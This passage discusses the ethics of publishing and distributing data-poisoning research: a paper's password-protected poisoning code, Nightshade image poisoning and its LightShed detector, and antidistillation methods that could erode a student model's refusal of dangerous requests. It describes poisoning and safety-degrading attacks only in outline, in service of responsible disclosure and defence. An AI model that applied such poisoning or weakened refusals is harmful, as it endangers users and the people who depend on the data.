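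*Distributed Denial of Science* raises two ethical questions about its own work: which data to poison and how to distribute it. The code for running the experiments and the instructions for checking a dataset's origin were released, but the poisoning code was protected with a password, like the poisoned files. The paper describes the false stories only in outline. A defence was also tested before the attack was published.

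Nightshade's developers can't put their program behind a password because it's meant for large numbers of artists. Heather Zheng has said that companies that use data ethically have nothing to fear, but her assurance is about trainers and doesn't cover users who upload altered pictures to somebody else's collection. Toolmakers could reduce that risk by refusing to disguise subjects where a mistake can be fatal, such as mushrooms and road signs, and by writing a machine-readable notice into every file. They could also give medical archives a detector, which would weaken artists' protection only a little because LightShed already finds nearly all Nightshade pictures.

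Developers of antidistillation methods have a similar duty to consider what else their methods could damage. Savani and colleagues note that their method can target any ability a company wants to influence in the student model. It could weaken the model's refusal of dangerous requests as well as its maths, so developers should test for that before anyone uses the method on a real product.
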